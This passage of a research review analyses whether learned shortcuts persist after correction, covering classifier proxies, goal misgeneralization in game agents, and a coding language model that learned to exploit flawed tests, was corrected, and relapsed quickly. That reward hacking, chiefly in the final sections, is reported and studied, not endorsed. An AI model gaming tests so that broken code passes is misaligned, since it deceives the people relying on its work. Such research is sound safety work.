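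Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains the whole network as usual on the biased data. It then discards the last layer, freezes the rest, and fits a new last layer on a small balanced set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. The new layer is fit by logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. The method repeats this fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights.

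Average accuracy hides reliance on a proxy, so researchers in this field report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and proxy the model handles worst. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained these percentages:

| Task | Proxy | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
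| CelebA (is the person blond?) | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (do two sentences contradict each other?) | words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (is a comment toxic?) | mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average falls because it weights the groups as the training data did, and on such data the proxy really was useful.

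Last-layer retraining works because the network had already learned the core feature but gave it too little weight. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the biased Waterbirds network scored 93.7% on its worst group without any retraining. Even a network trained with no exceptions to the match between bird and background reached 94% on the grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures. Qiu and colleagues found that last-layer retraining sharply reduced the weight their own networks placed on proxy neurons relative to core neurons.

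Last-layer retraining freezes the earlier layers, so the proxy stays there. Because those layers receive no gradient updates, the method can't show whether stored proxies resist gradient descent. It does show that a network can behave well while its earlier layers still encode the proxy.

Retraining the last layer also has limits. In one set of tests, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pairs of images, with an easy digit on top as the proxy and a harder image underneath as the core feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. A new last layer recovered the core feature well if the lower image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. In that case, the network had apparently learned too little about the harder image for any reweighting to help.

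In another example, classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to identify objects by texture. On pictures where texture and shape conflict, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with the texture information removed raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues also list an earlier model that was trained on both kinds of image and then trained further on ordinary ones. Networks trained on the mixture alone followed shape 34.7% of the time, but this model did so only 20.5% of the time. The preference for texture clearly came back when texture was useful again, though nobody measured how quickly.

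### Does training the whole network erase the proxy?

An experiment in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) bears on whether training every layer against a proxy also removes it from the earlier layers. It used group DRO, a method that trains the whole network while giving extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for standard training. After both networks were given a new last layer fitted on balanced data, they scored about the same, with 90% for group DRO and 91.1% for standard training. Izmailov and colleagues found similar results on their other data sets and concluded that such methods mostly improve the last layer, even though they train every layer.

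That comparison concerns how well the network represents the core feature. To test how well it represents the proxy, Izmailov and colleagues fitted one readout to the pretrained network and another to the same network after it had trained on the biased data. On Waterbirds and a set of satellite images, training did not make the proxy consistently easier or harder to read. On CelebA, the proxy was gender, and it became less readable in many models even though it predicted the label throughout training.

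Most of what a decoder finds in these networks was there before the biased training began, so the fact that a decoder can recover the background is weak evidence that the network learned to use it as a shortcut.

The evidence is clearer with bigger pretrained models. Izmailov and colleagues took ConvNext Large, an image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and fitted only a last layer for Waterbirds. It scored 94% on the worst group, and training its earlier layers on Waterbirds as well raised that to 94.3%. When a model has learned both features this thoroughly in pretraining, it mainly still has to learn how much weight to give each one.

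A better way to test for a leftover shortcut is to check whether the classifier can still be made to act on it. Lu and Ji (2026) built such a test in *Association Restoration Test*. For example, a classifier might be trained to tell small dogs from big ones on pictures in which small dogs are usually indoors. Within each class, Lu and Ji find the direction in the last hidden layer that separates indoor pictures from outdoor ones. They then triple each picture's component along that direction and pass the result to the classifier's own last layer. If the classifier has stopped using the setting, its output should change little.

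They ran the test on networks that had undergone various repairs. One repair, an adaptation of an unlearning method called SCRUB, penalises the network for keeping the proxy readable. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Dogs, normal | Dogs, amplified | CelebA, normal | CelebA, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.4 | 2.0 | 36.7 | 13.9 |
| New last layer | 86.0 | 74.6 | 81.7 | 57.2 |
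| Group DRO | 85.6 | 74.8 | 82.6 | 58.9 |
| Adapted SCRUB | 55.8 | 10.0 | 57.2 | 24.4 |
| Balanced data throughout | 77.4 | 75.2 | 80.6 | 77.9 |

Decoding gave similar results for the repaired networks, but amplification revealed differences between them. On the dog pictures, a linear readout identified the setting within each class with 95.1% accuracy after standard training and 95.2% on average after the repairs, including those designed to make the setting unreadable. Under amplification, networks with a new last layer showed a moderate weakness on the dog pictures and a large one on CelebA, while the shortcut returned almost in full in networks repaired with the unlearning method.

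The network trained on balanced data held up best, but Lu and Ji started it from the ImageNet weights, so it had never learned the shortcut. It serves as a control for the other networks and doesn't show whether retraining on balanced data would erase the shortcut from a biased one. Lu and Ji also leave it out of their averaged decoder scores, so it's unclear whether the network doesn't represent the misleading feature or represents it without using it.

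I would also put little weight on Lu and Ji's Waterbirds results, because their standard network scored only 11.8% on the worst group, far below the figures around 70% in the two earlier studies. The test is also sensitive to how much of the difference between the classes they remove before looking for the proxy. On CelebA, accuracy dropped by an average of 38.7 points when they removed none of it and 1.9 points when they removed all of it. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect, which is evidence against general damage to the network, but the size of the drop is hard to trust.

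Full fine-tuning doesn't erase a proxy that is still useful in the new data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray classifier in which one component responds to the annotations in the corner of the image. This behaviour appeared on 123 images before fine-tuning. It persisted on 122 of them after the last two layers were fine-tuned, and on 121 after all twelve were. The annotations followed the same conventions in the fine-tuning data, so they still helped the model classify images. A hospital that fine-tunes such a model on its own scans therefore couldn't rely on updating more layers to remove the behaviour.

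Other work tries to locate the shortcut in the network so that engineers can remove it directly. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that earlier blocks of layers typically help encode the proxy, while later blocks lose the core feature. The pattern varies with the data set and architecture, so no single layer is always the right one to retrain. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) splits the weight changes from fine-tuning into components and deletes those that encode the shortcut. This undoes part of the fine-tuning rather than correcting it with new examples.

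An experiment could settle the question for classifiers by training a network on biased data until it relies on the proxy, continuing to train all its weights on balanced data, and then comparing it with a network trained on balanced data from the start. The comparison should include how quickly each network picks up the shortcut when the old correlation returns. None of the studies above ran this experiment. Research on forgetting suggests that the speed of relearning could matter a good deal. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier findings that brief training on a few old examples can restore abilities that a network seemed to have lost.

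### From labels to goals

Even that experiment would leave many questions about agents unanswered. A classifier receives the correct label for every training picture, whatever it answers, so each picture that breaks the correlation trains it away from the proxy. An agent with a strong habit of following the proxy may never try the alternative, and so may never receive the reward that would correct the habit.

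A classifier also uses a proxy in a simpler way than an agent does. The network detects water, and its last layer treats that as evidence for "waterbird". In an agent, the same feature might affect how it recognises its surroundings, which situations it expects to lead to reward, and which action it takes next. Correcting one of these doesn't necessarily correct the others, and there may be no single layer that could be replaced to correct them all, as Kirichenko and colleagues did by replacing a classifier's last layer with a logistic regression.

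A classifier also does nothing to bring its proxy about. It labels a duck on grass as a landbird and takes no further action. We could say that it pursues the wrong goal or that it answers the wrong question, and testing it on more pictures would not show which description is right. We have much better grounds for saying that an agent has a goal when it crosses a maze, goes around a wall and reaches the wrong object, because the experimenter can move the object and see whether the agent follows.

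## Experiments on game-playing agents whose reward cue is moved

In the best-known experiments that move the rewarded object in a video game, the agent kept going to whatever used to accompany the reward. But most of these experiments tested the agent without training it further, so they don't show how long the behavior would have lasted if training had continued.

### The coin at the end of the level

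CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level, and nothing for anything else. Throughout training, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

The agent was a neural network that received only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. It learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the remaining reward. PPO uses the critic's estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

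After training, the researchers put the coin in random places that the player could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds consistently did the same.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often the agent would hit an invisible coin. They plot the failure rates without giving numbers, but they report that the agent missed visible coins less often than it would miss invisible ones, so the coin must have had some influence on its path.

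They then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. When the share was 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun. These agents saw randomly placed coins from the start of training, so the result is about preventing a proxy rather than removing one already learned.

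Exceptions that barely contradict the proxy do much less to weaken it. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a variant, they trained the mouse with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The mouse still relied on the corner unless that region was quite large, probably because going to the corner first adds only a few steps when the cheese is nearby.

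Another of their games used a proxy that was an earlier cause of reward, like the kitchen robot's lifting. The agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displayed the keys it already owned.

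### Does the agent represent the coin?

The coin agent's critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin in 950 game images did not discernibly change them. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor was also heading for the end of the level. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor ran straight through in all 114 cases. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall", although they were trained in the same run.

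Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask asked for help only after they had made mistakes. Further investigation suggests that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

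That would make the coin agent harder to repair than Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers, which already encoded the bird and needed only a new last layer. An agent with no representation of the coin would have to learn to detect it before it could learn to move toward it. The evidence is mixed, though, because the agent in the original experiment hit visible coins more often than invisible ones. The two studies trained separate agents, and some of them may have learned a weak response to the coin.

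### The agent that followed an anti-expert

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional simulated world, in an order that changed at random between episodes. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In some episodes, a partner bot visited the spheres in the correct order and dropped out at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. It was never rewarded for following, although part of its training required it to predict where the partner was.

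After training, the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, scoring far below the 0 or 1 that an agent usually gets by acting at random or doing nothing. It still navigated skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

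The agent's observations included its past rewards, so in principle it had the information it needed to stop. Shah and colleagues write that the agent kept following "even though the agent can observe that it is getting negative reward". The network's weights were frozen, so the penalties did not change them and were only another input, like the colour of a sphere.

To respond to that input, the network would have had to learn during training to abandon a partner after a penalty. Training never rewarded this, because the partner was always right. The team that built the agent suggests training it with a wider range of partners, so that it learns to follow only the reliable ones. The experiment does not show how long the agent would have kept following its partner if the same penalties had been used to update its weights.

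### Colour, shape and the word "goal"

Langosco and colleagues also rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked the way. They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the cause of this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades. They therefore built a simpler game with pure colours and small mazes without dead ends. Each training run took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they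 could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for a random agent. An agent heading for one object still stepped on the other first about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted a score of 80% as a full preference.

The researchers first trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most went to the yellow gem rather than the red line, as in the original study. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line.

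The way screens encode colour explains this behaviour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. A network can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. A network that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line on a black background, so it detects only the yellow gem and goes to it. If the line is green, the same network can detect both objects, and it may well choose the one with the familiar shape.

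To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The choice of channel thus explains much of the apparent preference for colour, but shape and other factors may also contribute.

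Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. They caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn a real concept of colour or shape, and expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

The word "goal" describes these agents' behaviour well, because they find their way around walls to an object wherever it is. This use of the word also fits Shah and colleagues' definition, which concerns only behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether a path looks more like the pursuit of some target or more like a fixed reaction to whatever is in front of the agent. Their formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly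 wandered. But they wrote simple programs to generate these paths, so the results check the formula and don't show that the coin agent passes the test.

The word "goal" is misleading when it suggests that the agent has a target in the terms we would use. "Goes to yellow things" predicts what most agents do when given a yellow gem and a red line, but it often fails when the line is green. In other cases, no single goal fits. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where shields gave protection but no points. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In longer tests, once the monsters were gone, the agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes, but it didn't ignore the apples. It behaved somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters".

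To retrain the agent, engineers would therefore have to break the correlation with the feature that the agent uses. Suppose they want the maze agents to look for lines and add red gems as decoys that earn nothing. An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a red gem on a black background, so it makes no mistakes for training to correct. Yellow gems would work better because they are visible in both the red and green channels, either of which an agent could have used to find a yellow line.

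### What rare exceptions cost

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how rare exceptions can be before training ignores them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) answer part of this question mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal, which training rewards, with a proxy goal, which it doesn't. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every best way to pursue the proxy is also a best way to pursue the true goal, and "distinguishing" if some best way to pursue the proxy earns true reward more than an amount C below the maximum.

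In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize average reward over the training levels, but never does so perfectly. Suppose it finds a policy whose average is within ε of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale rewards from 0 to 1. They state in their first theorem that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within this margin pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than β × C short of the best true reward there.

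Say that 1 training level in 1,000 separates the proxy from the true goal, and that the best policy scores 1 on every level. A policy that always pursues the proxy scores 1 on the other 999 levels, and at worst 0 on the exception. Its average is at least

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

A policy that ignores the difference between the two goals therefore loses at most 0.1% of the maximum average reward in training. If every level in deployment distinguishes the goals, the same policy can lose all of its reward.

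A loss this small is easy to miss. An engineer who tests the policy on 1,000 random training levels has a 37% chance of drawing none that distinguish the proxy from the true reward. Only about 23% of training batches of 256 levels would contain one, so most updates would carry no signal against the proxy.

The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, not that training will find it. The policy that pursues the true goal has a higher average, so it is also within the margin. Which of the two policies training finds depends on biases that make some features easier to learn than others. The theorem also requires imperfect optimization, because if ε were exactly 0, even one distinguishing level in a million would rule out a policy that failed on it.

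### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train for low regret instead of high average reward. Regret on a level is the shortfall from the best possible result there:

regret = best possible reward on the level − the policy's reward on the level

An adversary, in practice a program, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on the levels it finds. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on solvable mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of those. The aim is to minimize the worst-case regret, hence the name "minimax expected regret".

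The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training mix. This is because the policy can observe the whole level, so some policy acts optimally on every level and the smallest worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

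This guarantee holds only if the adversary can reach every kind of level and the reward stays correct in unusual ones. The bound weakens in proportion to the adversary's error. If the agent can't observe the whole level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the bound loosens further.

The adversary looks for high regret rather than low reward because an adversary that looks for low reward can choose unsolvable mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, since the agent's reward and the best possible reward are both zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a low-reward adversary with the cheese in the corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, and the agents performed badly even on ordinary levels.

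### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in mazes on a 13 × 13 grid. Their baseline was domain randomization, which trains agents on levels drawn from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in that mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Exceptions that domain randomization needed |
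|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | about 10% |

With fewer exceptions, the agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in the test. When 1 level in 1,000 is an exception, a run of 200 million steps still includes about 1,560 exceptions, so the agents failed despite encountering many of them.

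The two regret-based methods come from earlier work. One stores 4,096 levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and replays them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of an existing exception but couldn't turn an ordinary level into an exception.

Both methods usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than these occurred in the original mix. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. The best results came from ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible reward on each level. This version was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000, but took roughly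 twice as long to train.

The thresholds in the table depend on details of the game, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the dish task, the agent received six identical copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust when exceptions were rare. Extra copies of the dish's position made it much more likely to fail. This fits the two-weight model, in which the larger feature gains influence faster. In a linear model, six equal copies of a feature together gain influence six times as fast as one copy.

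### Where the regret method failed

The adversary can only replay exceptions that it finds. Every method in the main experiments failed in at least some tasks once exceptions became rare enough, and none could find exceptions that never occurred. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese freely, or change the numbers of keys and chests, it could prevent the failure even with no exceptions in the original mix. This requires an editing program that can produce the right kind of exception.

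Engineers rarely know the best possible reward on a level, so the more realistic version of the method uses the highest reward that the agent has earned there instead. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. An agent that wastes time on keys may never open the few chests quickly, so its best result stays low and the estimated regret is small. The adversary then doesn't select the levels that the agent most needs.

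Average success rates also hid failures at particular cheese positions. The researchers tested one agent from each training setup in a fixed maze, moving the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods succeeded at more of these positions, but some agents still failed at certain ones. A test with only a few positions could have missed these failures.

### Training on after the cue has moved

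No published study seems to have kept training the coin agent after moving the coin. Such an experiment would show how quickly the agent's habit of running right fades and how quickly it returns when the coin is moved back to the end. A few other experiments with continued training are similar.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in the dish task. When the dish failed to mark the cheese in 1 of every 1,000 training levels, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped going to the wrong object after the first 200 million steps. When such exceptions were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not make these agents as reliable as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. This is evidence that an established proxy can lose its influence over behaviour if training continues to include exceptions, and that it does so more slowly when they are rarer. Each setting had three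 runs, and the dish still marked the cheese in nearly every training level, so the correlation was weakened slightly but not broken.

In a game by Shah and colleagues, the correlation between chopping trees faster and earning more reward broke as the agent became more skilled. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. It learned continuously in a world that was never reset. At first it was so bad at chopping that going faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the world and then earned almost nothing for a long time.

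The agent eventually recovered, and it mostly left the trees alone when six or fewer remained and chopped when there were more. But when the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover. With no trees, no action earned a reward, so the agent could not learn from further training.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed which object was rewarded. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents to reach a different object. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They then tested which of two objects each agent chose, running 100 episodes for each of 276 possible pairs.

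The agents chose consistently enough that, in about 90% of held-out pairs, one score per object predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second object shared none of them. A feature that appeared in both stages became more attractive, and the second object's other feature ended up less attractive than it would have been without the overlap.

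To explain this, Brown and Young use ten numbers to model an agent that has 4.8 million weights. In a simplified version of their model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's colour and shape equally until their sum reaches a target. If the target is 4 and all values start at zero, training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If the next object is a black diamond, black and diamond also rise to 2, and red and cross don't change. If the next object is instead a red diamond, it already has a value of 2 from its colour, so red rises to 3 and diamond only to 1. The old red cross is then worth 5 and the new red diamond 4, and the model predicts that an agent with both in view would choose the old one 73% of the time.

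The old values survive in this calculation because the second-stage mazes contain no red cross, so the agent never loses reward by being drawn to one. This matches the case in the two-weight model where the proxy is absent, and that model would predict the persistence that Brown and Young found. Their result doesn't show that an old preference survives when acting on it reduces reward.

Training would lower the old object's value only if the object remained in the new mazes as a decoy, because in Brown and Young's model a more attractive decoy makes the agent less likely to reach the rewarded object. Brown and Young trained another 190 agents with decoys of various colours and shapes, but their analysis of persistence covers only the agents trained without decoys. They also used a single random seed per agent, and a version of their model that ignored the order of the two stages predicted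 the choices almost as well as the full one.

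## Language models whose reward is corrected partway through training

Researchers have let language models learn to exploit a flawed reward, then corrected the reward and kept updating the same weights. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on the coin agent. In the most detailed version, the model almost stopped exploiting the flaws within 20 updates, but it could still explain them when asked, and it soon went back to exploiting them when the flawed reward returned.

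### A coding model whose tests are repaired

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 3,200 programming problems. They scored each program by the fraction of tests it passed in an incomplete set. These tests had three known flaws, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers measured true performance with a complete set of tests, which they did not use in training. The model received only the problem statement, so it could discover the flaws only by trial and error.

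The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For about 100 steps, training mostly improved the model's programming, and its pass rate on the complete tests rose to 0.49. That rate then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86.

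Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. They date the onset of sustained hacking to step 164, when the hack rate reached 0.25. The rate later levelled off near 0.65.

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward, without telling it about the change. The elicited score in the table measures how well the model explains hacks when asked about them, and was 0.74 at the switch.

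| Reward after step 180 | Hack rate | Elicited score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests, as before | near 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Complete tests (correct reward) | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.04 to 0.07 | about 0.15 |

Under the correct reward, the hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03. The share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 0.49. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed tests for one copy, and its hack rate reached the onset level of 0.25 in 22 steps, about 7.5 times faster than the first time.

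Hacking fell so quickly partly because the switch came when the hack rate was only 40%. In the theory section's one-logit model of a habit, each update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the hack rate. At 40% this is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. In that model, falling to 6% would take 53 times as long from a hack rate of 99.9% as from 40%. GRPO usually also divides the scores by their spread within the group, which reduces the factor to about 11. A correction could therefore work much more slowly if it came when the model was hacking almost all the time.

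### What the elicited score measures

To compute the elicited score, Beigi and colleagues questioned each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) about the same fixed set of hacks. They asked whether a program solves the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and by what concrete mechanism it could pass the evaluator without solving the task. The score is the share of hacks for which the judging models gave all three answers at least 4 out of 5. Questioning the model revealed more than reading its reasoning did, since about a third of the exploit mechanisms it could explain never appeared in that reasoning.

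The score stayed near 0.73 throughout the 80 steps of correct reward. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the correct reward suppressed the model's use of the exploits without measurably reducing its ability to recognise them.

That conclusion fits the data, but a model can recognise a flaw without being inclined to exploit it. An honest code reviewer would score well on these questions too, because the job includes explaining how a bad program could pass incomplete tests. The wording also hints at the answers, since the second question mentions an incomplete test harness and the third asks directly for a mechanism. For the first question, the marking scheme rewards a clear and specific verdict but doesn't tell the judges which verdict is right, so a model that had only learned to write fuller explanations would gain marks.

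In some of the other models that Beigi and colleagues trained, a greater ability to explain hacks also did not mean more frequent hacking. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the highest elicited score in its comparison group, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time. Frequent hacking appeared only in models that could explain hacks.

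There is better evidence that the model draws on this ability when it hacks. Beigi and colleagues found directions in the model's activations associated with each of the three kinds of answer, and removed the activity along them. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator hardly changed (0.61 before, 0.59 after). However, ordinary failures became more common. The result shows that whatever those directions encode contributes to hacking, but not that they encode a motive to hack.

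The ability persisted under the correct reward, which put little pressure on the model to lose it. Training scored only the programs, not the answers to the three questions, and being able to spot a hack does not lower a program's score. Recognising a wrong program probably also helps the model write a correct one. The case therefore resembles the absent proxy in the two-weight model, whose weight is never updated, or the classifiers whose earlier layers still encoded the background after a new last layer had corrected their answers.

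### How much of the fast relapse is memory?

The relapse is more informative than the questions because it shows what the model does. But comparing its 22 steps with the 164 steps of the first onset overstates the evidence for the memory explanation, because the 164 steps start from a model that had never trained in this environment. In that run, the model's clear verdicts on correctness became common at step 27, its predictions of what the tests would accept at step 47, and its explanations of exploits at step 103. A model at step 260 doesn't have to repeat any of this. Counted from step 103, the first onset took 61 steps, so the relapse was 2.8 times as fast. Counted from step 124, when the combined score passed 0.35, the first onset took 40 steps, so the relapse was 1.8 times as fast.

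For a closer comparison, Beigi and colleagues' forecasting data sort 200 checkpoints from before the onset by hack rate and elicited score. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score reached a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. The corrected model also had a low hack rate and a high score, and it took 22 steps to reach 25%. So after 80 steps of correct reward, it was about as close to sustained hacking as an uncorrected model that hadn't yet started. That is worrying, but the factor of 7.5 mostly reflects how much the original model still had to learn.

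Leftover hacking could also produce a fast relapse. The corrected model still hacked 3% of the time, so training on the flawed tests could reinforce hacks from the first step. In the one-logit model, a hacking rate that starts at 0.4% takes 7.4 times as long to reach 25% as one that starts at 3%. If GRPO divides by the spread of scores, a starting rate of about 0.09%, rather than 0.4%, gives the same ratio. A small difference in starting rates could account for the whole speed-up without any stored knowledge of exploits.

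However, by the time the flawed tests returned, about half of the model's programs were solving their problems properly and earning high scores. This should have slowed the relapse, because a hack's score exceeds the group's average by less when many of the other answers also score well.

A control could separate these explanations. Beigi and colleagues could train a copy of the model on the complete tests from the start, for the same 260 steps, and then switch it to the flawed tests. That copy would have learned to program in this environment without ever being rewarded for a hack. They report no such control for the relapse. They trained seven models but switched the reward for only one, and they don't say how many times they repeated the switch.

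Research on forgetting shows how to adjust for leftover behaviour. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares how fast models relearn facts with how fast a control learns them. The models that had learned the facts before still began ahead of the control, so a faster gain might only have reflected that head start. A regression estimated the advantage in learning speed for facts with no remaining head start. The estimate was positive in every fit, although it partly extrapolates beyond the data. The same adjustment for the 3% of leftover hacks would make Beigi and colleagues' result much easier to interpret.

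The length of the correction also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar, then trained on a version with some rules deleted, then returned to the original. It relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a network with random weights learned them, but this advantage disappeared if the training without the rules lasted long enough. The simplest rules always took the trained network longer to relearn than a new network took to learn them, because the trained network first had to undo their suppression. We can't tell from a single relapse after 80 steps whether hacking would return as quickly after 800 or 8,000.

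### Random reward

In the third copy of the table, every program received a random reward between 0 and 1. Within 70 steps, the elicited score fell to about 0.15, which Beigi and colleagues describe as the honest baseline. They conclude that the ability persists under any consistent reward, whether or not that reward favors hacking, and decays under an inconsistent one.

The fall in the hack rate makes this hard to accept as it stands. On average, a random reward pushes the model towards neither honest programs nor hacks, yet the hack rate was far below its level at the switch. Random updates may have damaged the model in general. A damaged model would explain code less clearly, and it would also hack less, because a hack has to run and pass the tests too. Beigi and colleagues report no measure of general coding ability for this copy.

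Another possibility is that the model was returning to its original behaviour. Many GRPO set-ups penalise a model for moving away from its original version. If this one did, the penalty was the only consistent pressure left once the rewards were random, and it would have moved both the hack rate and the explanations back towards where they began. Either account would explain the result without a special link between consistent rewards and the memory of exploits. Telling them apart would require measuring the model's other skills alongside its skill at spotting flaws.

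### Exploits that stop paying

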